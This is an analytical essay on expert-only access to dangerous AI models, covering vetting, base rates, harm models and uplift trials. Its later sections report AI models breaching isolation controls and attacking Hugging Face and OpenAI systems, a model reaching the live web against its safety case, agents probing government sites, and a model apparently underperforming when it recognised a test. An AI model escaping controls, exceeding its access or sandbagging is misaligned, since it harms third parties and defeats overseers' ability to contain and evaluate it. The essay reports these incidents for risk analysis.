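| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

With the low bar, the test catches most of the spies, but about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who does. Far fewer loyal employees fail with the high bar, but eight of the ten spies pass. The high bar classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would be correct for 99.9%.

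The reason is that loyal employees outnumber spies by 999 to 1. Let b be the base rate, s the share of spies who fail the test, and f the share of loyal employees who fail it. The chance that someone who fails is a spy is then

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

With the low bar, s is 0.8 and f is about 0.16, so the fraction is about 0.0008/0.1606, which means about 0.5% of the people who fail are spies. To raise that share to half while still catching eight spies in ten, the test would have to cut the share of loyal employees who fail from 16% to about 0.08%, a 200-fold reduction.

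The same arithmetic applies to a psychological questionnaire or any other test for dangerous people. The rarer they are, the more people the test wrongly flags for each one it finds. If 1 in 10,000 of the 8,902 people approved to use select agents wanted to cause an epidemic, there would probably be one such person or none, but a test with the low bar would still flag about 1,400 people.

A supporter of screening could still defend refusing everyone who failed the low-bar test, since this would remove eight of the ten spies and only 16% of the workforce. An employer that did this would end the careers of 1,598 innocent people. Refusing someone access to an AI model does much less damage to them, and a company that feared a catastrophe might accept many wrongful refusals to prevent one. The base rate doesn't make such a policy irrational, but it does make failing the test very poor evidence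 against any one person, so the company would have to refuse people it had good reason to think innocent.

This reply holds only if the test catches most of the dangerous people. The committee drew on 57 polygraph studies, all about specific incidents and most using mock crimes. It expected the polygraph to do worse in general screening, where the questions are vaguer, and worse still against spies who had prepared for it. No comparable evidence exists for a test that predicts whether a biologist will misuse a model.

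A second test can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the 1,606 people who fail the low-bar polygraph take another test that is equally accurate but independent of the first. On average it would flag about 6 of the 8 spies and 256 of the loyal employees, so around 2.4% of those who failed both would be spies. That is about five times the share among those who failed the first test, but there would still be about 40 innocent people for every spy. Real tests might not be independent, since an anxious employee might well fail both. The committee thought that combining methods was promising in theory, but found no serious research on it.

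It advised using a failed polygraph, if at all, only as a reason to investigate further. It also said the test probably had some value in deterring spies and prompting confessions, because people believe it works. But managers who trust the polygraph too much may relax their other precautions around everyone who has passed.

### What the biosecurity board advised

In 2009 NSABB had to decide whether every laboratory with select agents should adopt a personnel reliability programme. The US government developed these programmes for people who work with nuclear and chemical weapons. They can include interviews with acquaintances, psychological tests, polygraphs, drug tests, credit checks and continuing supervision.

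The board began by listing the qualities it would want in a person with access to dangerous pathogens, including a clean criminal record, a good attitude to safety rules, resistance to coercion, and "emotional stability and capacity for sound judgment". Supporters of expert-only access hope vetting will select for similar qualities. The board found some of these qualities extremely hard to measure objectively. It also wasn't clear that people who had them were less likely to become insider threats.

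Psychological assessment can detect major mental disorders, but the board thought that identifying malicious intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible. Debt might make someone easier to bribe, but graduate students and tenured professors have such different finances that an employer would learn almost nothing from a credit check. Medical examinations are useful for safety, since staff must be fit enough to wear a respirator, but the board knew of no evidence that these examinations protect against insiders.

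The board therefore advised against a compulsory national programme, although institutions could set up their own. It feared that a heavy burden would drive talented young scientists into other fields and push research to countries with weaker rules. It also suggested that treating these scientists differently could isolate them from their colleagues and make an insider attack more likely.

Instead, it wanted employers to call an applicant's previous supervisors rather than rely on letters of reference, and to check public records of scientific misconduct. It wanted the FBI to keep checking approved people against its databases about every six months, and staff to report worrying behaviour by colleagues. It thought most such behaviour would come from a temporary problem such as a divorce or a death in the family. Because a student may be afraid to report a professor, it wanted laboratories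 to make clear in advance whom to tell. The experts it consulted named attentive leadership and close working relationships most often as the best protection.

Culp (2013), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, accuses American microbiologists and their regulators of wishful thinking about insiders. He extends the charge to the expert panels that found existing checks adequate soon after the FBI named Ivins. NSABB's advice does have a serious gap, because the board received no briefing on what the anthrax investigation had found about personnel checks. The board also reported almost two years before the psychiatrists described the unread letters and the interview that never took place.

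The board also applied a double standard. It rejected psychological tests for lack of evidence that they worked, but recommended good leadership mainly because many people had told it that leadership mattered. Reporting by colleagues may also be less common than the board hoped. The two federal departments that oversee select agents run confidential reporting systems open to anyone, which have received no more than five reports a year since 2015. Staff may be telling a supervisor instead, or keeping quiet.

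Still, the Ivins case doesn't show that the board was wrong about the tests. The Army didn't need a new test, because Ivins had named his psychiatrist on a form. Following up would have required an interview, which is closer to the board's advice about calling former employers than to a polygraph.

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, reach similar conclusions in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), based on thefts, sabotage and killings by trusted staff. They wrote the guide because most advice for the nuclear industry describes good practice without the failures that made it necessary. They warn managers not to assume that background checks will solve the problem, that colleagues will recognise warning signs, or that staff follow the security rules. They also advise against relying on any single safeguard, since an insider may know how it works, and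 against ignoring employees' grievances.

These cases are convincing examples of failure, but Bunn and Sagan chose them because something had gone wrong. Warning signs look much clearer once people know what happened. A laboratory that investigated every eccentric or unhappy scientist would, like the polygraph examiner, put many innocent people under suspicion for each real threat. This would do less harm if the laboratory responded first with a conversation or an offer of help rather than dismissal.

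Bunn and Sagan's most useful observation for companies that vet experts may be that high-security organisations with a strong sense of loyalty find it harder to accept that an insider could be a threat. In the *Transcript Insider Threats Panel* (2017), a discussion of their later book, one of them contrasts these organisations with diamond mines and casinos, which expect their own staff to steal. Yet Bunn and Sagan report that insiders commit a large fraction of thefts even from heavily guarded sites. A casino watches all its dealers, including those it trusts, so it doesn't have to predict which of them will steal.

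## How much do the number of users and their existing skill matter?

A company that can't tell which of its approved users are dangerous can still limit how many users it has. People who defend expert-only access as a form of control rely on this. But vetting for expertise partly undermines their argument, because it admits the people who could do most with a model's answers. Whether the restriction reduces risk overall depends largely on how many fewer users there are and how much more harm each could do.

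### A simple model of expected harm

For deliberate misuse of an AI model, the expected harm in a year is roughly

N × p × s × D

where N is the number of people with access, p is the chance that each of them attempts a catastrophic misuse that year, s is the chance of success that the AI adds to an attempt, and D is the damage a success would do. If an attempt would succeed 2% of the time without the model and 5% of the time with it, s is 3%.

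Suppose, for illustration, that under open access a model has 100 million users, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of attempting misuse each year. That makes ten expected attempts a year. Most of these people have little relevant skill, so the model raises their chance of success by only 1 in 1,000. It therefore adds 0.01 expected successes a year, or one a century.

Now suppose that only 10,000 experts have access, and that each is as likely as anyone else to attempt misuse. Together they would make one attempt every thousand years. Because they know how to use the model's answers, it raises their chance of success by 10 percentage points, which gives 0.0001 extra expected successes a year. If a success does the same damage in both cases, restriction makes the expected harm 100 times smaller, because there are 10,000 times fewer users and the model helps each of them only 100 times as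 much.

The experts in this example have no better judgment or ethics than the public. They would have to be 100 times more likely than the public to attempt misuse before the restriction lost its benefit. Even that rate would be only one attempt every ten years among 10,000 experts.

The experts would also have the model under open access. If they were 100 times more likely to misuse it under either policy, open access would lead to about 0.02 successes a year and restriction to 0.01, so restriction would still halve the harm. Restriction loses its whole benefit only if it makes the approved group more dangerous, for example by attracting people who want the tool for the wrong reasons, as Jeremy Howard fears.

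The table changes the inputs.

| Change to the example | Successes a year, open access | Successes a year, expert access | Restriction divides harm by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Approved users are a sixth as likely to attempt misuse | 0.01 | 0.000017 | 600 |
| Restriction makes approved users 100 times likelier to attempt it | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| The programme grows to 1 million equally skilled users | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
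| It grows to 100,000, and restriction makes them 10 times likelier to attempt misuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| The model adds 1 in 100 to the public's chance of success | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| The model adds only 1 in 100,000 to the public's chance | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Refusals and monitoring stop nine in ten of the public's attempts | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 |

The one-sixth figure in the second row comes from Swedish data on violent crime among very able men, and it may not apply to catastrophic misuse. Even if it does, selecting for ethics improves the result only sixfold, while cutting the number of users improves it 10,000-fold. But a programme can lose that advantage if it grows and its selection is modestly bad, and neither change would look alarming by itself.

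Experts may also do more damage than novices when they succeed. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, distinguishes the danger that AI may lower the barriers for people without expertise from the danger that it may help sophisticated groups develop something worse than they could before. If an expert's success did ten times as much damage as a novice's, restriction would reduce the harm in the original example by a factor of 10 rather than 100.

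Nobody has a good estimate of p. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that between December and August Anthropic disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. That count only weakly supports the example's figure of ten attempts a year, even though the two are close, because Anthropic found it difficult to determine what these people intended. Two of the cases involved researchers who wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic took the cases as evidence of dual-use research linked to hostile states that routinely evade its access controls.

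If those cases are typical, people who attempt misuse are much more skilled than the average user, and the example underestimates the danger of open access. If one of the ten yearly attempts came from someone with an expert's skill, expected successes would rise from 0.01 to about 0.11, nearly all of them from that person. The benefit of restriction would then depend almost entirely on whether vetting kept that person out.

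### When well-meaning people act alone

The model so far includes only people who mean to do harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes a different problem, in which several people want to do good and any one of them can take a step that affects everybody. Each estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. If the step is in fact harmful, most of them will probably see this and refrain, but it takes only one person to go ahead, and that will be the person who most overestimates the step's value.

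If several laboratories have each worked out how to make a virus spread more easily, each must decide whether to publish. Even if all the scientists are careful and honest, the more laboratories there are, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge the danger and publish.

If each person has a 1% chance of misjudging, the formula used earlier for laboratory accidents gives about a 5% chance that at least one of five people will misjudge, and about 63% for 100 people. With 10,000 people it is practically certain. To keep the overall chance at 1% among 10,000 people, each person's chance would have to be about one in a million. That is 10,000 times lower than 1%, and no measured difference in judgment between experts and the public is close to that large.

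This weakens the case for a large programme of carefully chosen users, but it doesn't make open access any safer. The risk also depends on who is able to act. Someone without a laboratory can't run a dangerous experiment, however badly she misjudges it, so until recently few people could run one, even though anyone could read the literature. AI would enlarge that group if it gave more people the means to act.

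The calculation assumes that people's mistakes are independent. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, a group of any size would have the same 1% chance as one person. In practice only some mistakes are shared. If half of each person's 1% comes from an error that everyone makes together, the chance that at least one of 100 people goes ahead falls from 63% to about 40%.

Shared errors therefore reduce the curse, but they also make the obvious remedy of asking other people less effective. If five people vote, the chance that a majority misjudges is about 1 in 100,000 when their errors are independent and about 1 in 200 when the errors are half shared.

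People who consult the same AI model may well share its errors. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, a September 2026 model, both expert and generalist users reported that it kept proposing the same design however they phrased their requests. It also gave optimistic plans and reassured users about practical obstacles until someone challenged it. These tests concerned weapons scenarios and mostly used a version without the usual safeguards, so the problem may be milder in ordinary research. Still, a scientist who asks a colleague to check her plan gets less protection from errors if the colleague consults the same model.

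Bostrom and his co-authors propose several remedies. People can share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each can treat the others' restraint as evidence against acting. A scientist who finds that ten other laboratories could have published the same result and didn't should suspect that she has underestimated the danger. People can also agree to defer to a majority or an institution, even when they privately disagree. Bostrom and his co-authors call this idea a principle of conformity and apply it to vetoes as well as actions, because a group in which any one member can veto a step will block too many good ones.

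Conformity can do harm when the lone dissenter is right, as some whistleblowers have been. It is also hard to practise inside an access programme. The approved users work for hundreds of organisations, many of them competitors, and may not know who else has considered and rejected the same experiment.

### What AI adds for novices

The example's most important guesses are how much a model adds to a novice's chance of success and how much it adds to an expert's. Researchers have begun to test such guesses by comparing people who use AI with similar people who have only the internet.

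Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave about half of them access to the leading models of summer 2025, with safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on basic tasks of the kind virologists perform. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

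Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The result doesn't rule out a useful benefit from those models, but it is evidence against a dramatic one. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle equipment teaches more than reading about it.

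An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also had inexperienced people attempt a real procedure, but Hong and colleagues count it among studies that were very small or short.

AI helped far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, and the other 47 each worked only one way. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio.

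Experts had taken four of the same tests without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. On questions about human pathogens, the novices scored 41% and the experts 31%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models also often did better on their own than when novices used them.

The novices were also badly calibrated. When they said they were completely certain, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. AI made their confidence a somewhat better guide to their accuracy.

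These results probably understate what a novice could do with the models of late 2026, which are more than a year newer than those tested. Companies have published few trials of their own. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one at Anthropic and none at six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the Anthropic trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days on a written plan.

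### What AI adds for trained scientists

Anthropic has tested biologists with doctorates, but only on written work. In its trial of Claude Mythos Preview, participants had 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had already published. Six had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders looked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

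Plans written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 fatal errors on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than the internet-only group's. No participant produced a complete plan, and the best plan had two fatal errors. Anthropic cautions that even a perfect plan would be hard for an expert to carry out.

Groups this small give unsteady results. Biologists using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those using the newer Opus 4.6, although the Opus 4.5 group had four days to finish rather than three. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that Opus 4.6 may have recognised it was being tested and performed below its ability. Across several generations of models, the paper finds a large benefit for gathering information but a small and uncertain one for completing the whole chain of work.

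In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic tested whether AI can replace specialist knowledge. It paired each of six biologists with a person skilled at using AI and asked each pair to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. The teams took 16 hours, and the graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

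Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with two specialists and three generalists. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. The specialists noticed some technical problems that the model had missed. Neither exercise included a team without AI, so the claim that AI closed a gap between the groups depends on the reasonable assumption that specialists would have done better than generalists without it.

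### Whose ability rose more

Novices have made the most striking gains on written tests, where AI raised their scores from near the bottom to above those of unaided experts. But the harm model depends on how many percentage points AI adds to the chance of success, and multiplying a tiny chance many times can still add very little.

Suppose a harmful project has five stages, all of which must succeed. A novice has a 5% chance at each stage, and AI raises it to 17%, as it did for accuracy in the computer trial. Her chance of completing the project rises about 450-fold, from 1 in 3.2 million to 1 in 7,000. An expert starts with a 50% chance at each stage, and AI raises it to 60%. Her chance of completing the project rises only about 2.5-fold, from about 3% to 8%. Yet in percentage points, AI adds over 300 times as much to the expert's chance as to the novice's. If restriction cut the number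 of users 10,000-fold, it would still reduce the harm about 30-fold, compared with 100-fold in the original example.

Few studies have compared people of different skill on the same task. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) compared 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. But Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares note in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) that the benefit was mild at most and not statistically significant. GPT-4 is also long out of date. In chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that people with more expertise benefited more from the model, although non-experts using it also did significantly better than people with only the internet.

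Hong and colleagues found no sign that how much AI helped participants depended on their reasoning ability or previous experience of biology. However, they could test this on only one task, and everyone in the trial was nearly a beginner. As with studies of ability among surgeons, a narrow range of experience makes any effect of experience harder to see.

People with skills between those of a beginner and a leading specialist may gain the most from AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training can ask better questions than a novice and recognise more wrong answers, while an expert in a neighbouring field can use AI to fill gaps in her knowledge. A specialist mostly gains speed. The crop exercises fit this pattern, since general microbiologists caught up with people who had studied plant disease for years. If the pattern holds, a programme that admits anyone with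 a biology doctorate will include many of the people whose abilities AI increases most.

Chan and colleagues also warn against comparing the sizes of these effects directly, because the trials range from multiple-choice questions to laboratory work. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of trained scientists in a physical laboratory, which is the evidence most needed for the harm model. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wants researchers to start piloting such studies now, and says nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects in the real world.

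The case for restricting access to limit the number of users is therefore better supported than any particular figure. The 1 in 1,000 and the 1 in 10 remain guesses. If experts and the public were equally likely to attempt misuse, restricting access to experts would reduce the risk unless they gained more than 10,000 times as much per person as the public. Nothing in the trials suggests a gap that large, but they can't rule one out because they didn't measure anyone's chance of completing a whole harmful project.

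### When open models catch up

Another assumption of the model is that people without approval have no comparable tool. This stops being true once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable AI model, which seems to take only months in some areas. Mythos Preview, which went to selected partners in April 2026, scored 57% on virology questions that included images. By November, the best open model in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored 56% on the text-only questions from the same test. The two sets of questions differed, but experts had scored about 22% on the first and 21% on the second.

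On the human pathogen questions, all 13 open models in the report beat the expert reference of 31%, scoring from 48% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues found that the leading models of mid-2025 averaged 41%, though on an earlier version of the test. These tests measure knowledge, and open models may be further behind on long projects. Some specialised tools have no lag. Chan and colleagues cite a review of 57 leading AI tools for biology, in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were already fully open.

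If an open model arrives six months after a restricted one and everyone can use it equally well, restriction prevents six months of extra risk. In the original example, ten years of open access would lead to 0.1 expected successes. Restricting the model for the first six months would lower this by 5%, to about 0.095.

A company that restricts every new model does better than this, because the public is then always using something older. Suppose that the chance of success AI adds for the public doubles every year. If open models stay L months behind, the yearly risk is lower than under immediate open access by a fraction of

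1 − 2^(−L/12)

A lag of three months reduces the risk by 16%, six months by 29%, and a year by 50%. If the added chance doubled every three months instead, a six-month lag would reduce the risk by 75%, so the same lag reduces the risk more when AI is improving quickly. But all these reductions are far below the 99% in the example when no open model existed.

How defenders use the time could matter more than the delay itself. If they used the six months to build protections that halved the later risk, expected successes over ten years would fall from 0.1 to about 0.048. Building them that quickly is more plausible for software than for biology, where defences take longer to build.

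Companies that publish open models make a related argument about added risk. Reflection AI rates the biological risk of its open model, Beam, as "Limited", partly because Beam doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding Beam would leave the others available. But if every company compares its model only with the last few open ones, each release can add little risk by that measure while the releases together greatly increase what the public can do.

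By the same reasoning, restriction makes sense only until an equally capable open model is available. After that, releasing the restricted model would add almost nothing to anyone's chance of causing harm, so keeping it restricted prevents very little while still denying people its benefits. A skilled person with bad intentions would prefer the open model, because no company could monitor her use of it.

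## How expert-only access to AI has worked so far

In 2026, vetted security teams used restricted models to repair important software, and no AI company seems to have reported that an approved user caused a serious attack. But outsiders reportedly gained access to the most closely guarded model on its first day. The worst known accidents happened inside the AI companies, where researchers had more expertise and fewer restrictions than any customer. Most of these events are better evidence about timing and controls than about anyone's judgment.

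### Flaws that defenders found and fixed

The clearest benefit came in April, when Mozilla released Firefox 150. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that the release fixed 271 vulnerabilities its team had found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22.

Many of the 271 vulnerabilities were probably minor. The official advisory for Firefox 150 listed more than 40 entries from the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities but credited only three to Claude, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*. Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the 271. The model's main contribution was therefore doing a lot of skilled work quickly, which is still valuable because few organisations can hire enough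 elite researchers to read all their code.

Mozilla's engineers needed the skill to tell real flaws from false alarms, but they didn't need to be wiser than other people. The restriction also shouldn't get credit for all 271 repairs, because Mozilla could have run the same search if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. But attackers could then have searched Firefox's public code at the same time.

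The head start was long enough for Firefox, whose users could install the repairs more than a month before Anthropic first released a model of this class to the general public. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic released that model, Fable 5, on 9 June, and gave Mythos 5 to the partners who already had Mythos Preview.

The other partners' gains are harder to judge. Anthropic said in June that they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, or about 200 for each of the roughly 50 partners. It did not say how many they had fixed, but said that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching the flaws found with the model. An attacker with a similar model could still find and exploit any flaw that a partner had not fixed, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months.

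Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. Even after the June expansion, Project Glasswing had about 200 partners. Many of them maintain software that other organisations use, so their repairs protect people far beyond the partners themselves. But a water company with its own outdated control software would get little protection from a repair to somebody else's code.

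### Outsiders with access to Mythos

A small group of outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, helped by a member who worked for a contractor, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its outside suppliers, according to a spokesperson quoted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026). The company said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Through Vendor System*. Members of the group told Bloomberg that they were trying out unreleased models and weren't using them for hacking.

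If their account is true, someone with trusted access broke the rules, and unvetted people then used the model without doing any known harm. Someone who believes in expert judgment would expect roughly the opposite. But these were a few enthusiasts who gave a journalist a demonstration, and anyone who wanted the model for an attack would have kept quiet.

The group had reportedly been using the model since its launch, about two weeks before Anthropic's statement. Anthropic said it was investigating a report, so its own monitoring may not have detected the group. Better checks on Project Glasswing's partners would not have prevented this if the weak point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers.

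The number of partners also understates how many people had access. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* (2026) cites Fortune's report that thousands of individuals at about 40 launch partners could use the model. David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" at that scale. His further claim that hostile states almost certainly had Mythos too was a guess, but his point about scale is sound and weakens any argument for the programme that relies on a small number of users.

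### Nationality and government approval

Anthropic had chosen its partners mostly for the importance of their software. In June, the US government imposed a different criterion when it barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Around the same time, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved.

Nationality is almost no guide to whether someone weighs evidence fairly, knows the limits of her knowledge or stops work when a gauge reads low. It could have some bearing on ethical restraint, because a foreign government may be able to threaten an engineer's family, and American prosecutors can reach a thief in Ohio more easily than one abroad. The rules for select agents reflect this concern, but they exclude only people from particular countries and people the authorities suspect of working for a foreign power. The June order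 made no such distinctions. It would have excluded a careful Canadian who maintains hospital software, but not Bruce Ivins, the American scientist the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

The order also conflicted with Anthropic's reasons for giving access. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to more organisations abroad. An attack on their software would be just as damaging after the order as before, and a flaw in a widely used foreign product can harm Americans too.

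Government approval could select for good judgment if officials looked for it. Officials may also know things a company can't find out, such as who secretly controls an applicant. But they could just as easily favour large employers or political allies. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the government hadn't published details of the voluntary review both companies' models go through. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether an approved customer is safer than a rejected one or just has better connections.

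### Misuse and the missing rate

The most relevant published evidence on misuse is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These included cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse, and the people behind them used the older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it was illicit distillation, which means using a model's answers without permission to train another model.

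This is mildly encouraging, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, and an attack by a Glasswing partner would have been notable. But it isn't good evidence that vetting works, because Fable 5 went on general release in June and its unvetted users don't appear in the other cases either. The models may have been too new, or their safeguards too strong, for misuse to show up in either group. The list also leaves out the group that gained access to Mythos in April, presumably because Anthropic didn't consider their actions malicious.

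Anthropic can also report only what it notices. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, says the company disclosed that its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse, which are automated filters for dangerous requests and answers, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months.

Misuse can be hard to separate from legitimate expertise. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more harmful. Someone who applies for a research grant probably has a laboratory and a scientific career, so this person might have met several of the conditions for expert access. They may also have been sincere. Ron Fouchier did his bird flu research openly and with public money, and the scientists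 who thought it reckless never suggested that he meant harm.

None of the companies seems to have published how many vetted users it has suspended or caught misusing a model. OpenAI concedes on *Request Daybreak Access*, its application page for cybersecurity customers, that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but gives no figures.

Even a confirmed count of zero misuse cases would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose 3,000 people at Anthropic's first partners used Mythos Preview for four months, or 1,000 user-years in total. If one user in 100 misused the model each year, we would expect ten cases, so a count of zero would be strong evidence of a lower rate. But by the statistical rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory infections, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 a year. At that rate, a programme with 10,000 users would have about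 30 cases of misuse a year.

Such a short record is almost useless for judging the risk of catastrophic misuse. By the same rule, a programme with 10,000 users would have to run for 3,000 years without an attempt before it could show that fewer than 1 in 10 million users attempt such misuse each year. All these figures also assume that the company would notice and report any misuse.

To tell whether vetting had chosen better people, a company would need to compare the misuse rate among vetted users with the rate among ordinary customers using a similar model with similar monitoring. Without that comparison, a low rate among vetted users might only mean that people behave well when they know the company can see what they are doing and their employer would find out about misuse.

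### Accidents among the AI companies' own researchers

The people with the most privileged access work for the AI companies. They use new models before anyone else does, sometimes with reduced safeguards, to measure what a model can do.

OpenAI was running a test of this kind in July when its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack.

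Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing. Axios reported that Anthropic had accidentally given the models internet access, so they hadn't escaped from anything. Anthropic's researchers believed the models were offline, just as the CDC staff who sent out anthrax believed it was dead.

At OpenAI, one cause seems to have been that the company misjudged where the danger lay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly its staff's everyday use of frontier models and its largest training runs. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation, which appears to have been neither everyday staff use nor one of the largest training runs.

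OpenAI then gave up substantial time and computing power. It paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model is rewarded for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. For models above a certain capability, it extended monitoring to all such training and to evaluations with tools, and estimated that the monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed to run them. It also redesigned its research systems so that a model could not reach the internet through a single breach.

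About a month later, on 20 September, a research model that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web gained limited access to the real one anyway and used a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case (its formal argument that the work was safe) had assumed this couldn't happen. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools.

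The researchers responsible knew as much about these models as anyone, and they already knew from the July accident that this kind of failure could happen. Like Fouchier's estimate for his laboratory, their safety case was only as reliable as its assumptions, and they still missed a way that one of those assumptions could fail.

OpenAI's reaction was more impressive than its foresight. The company prudently gave up time in a competitive industry to prevent a harm that hadn't yet occurred, but it was also under pressure. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites that summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that lawmakers and technical experts were already urging AI companies to slow down. *OpenAI gets cautious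 as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. That gave them reasons both to keep releasing products and to look responsible.

OpenAI resumed the work on 1 October. Its later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes controls that rely less on researchers noticing a problem. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI continually uses its strongest models to test the barriers. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, then gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The 35 seconds doesn't include the time a person takes to decide whether to order a halt, which may still be the slowest part.

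### Keeping cryptographic findings secret

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

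Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was still choosing new standards and could drop weak ones. Anthropic therefore published findings that could do little damage and withheld those that could do more, as a prudent researcher would.

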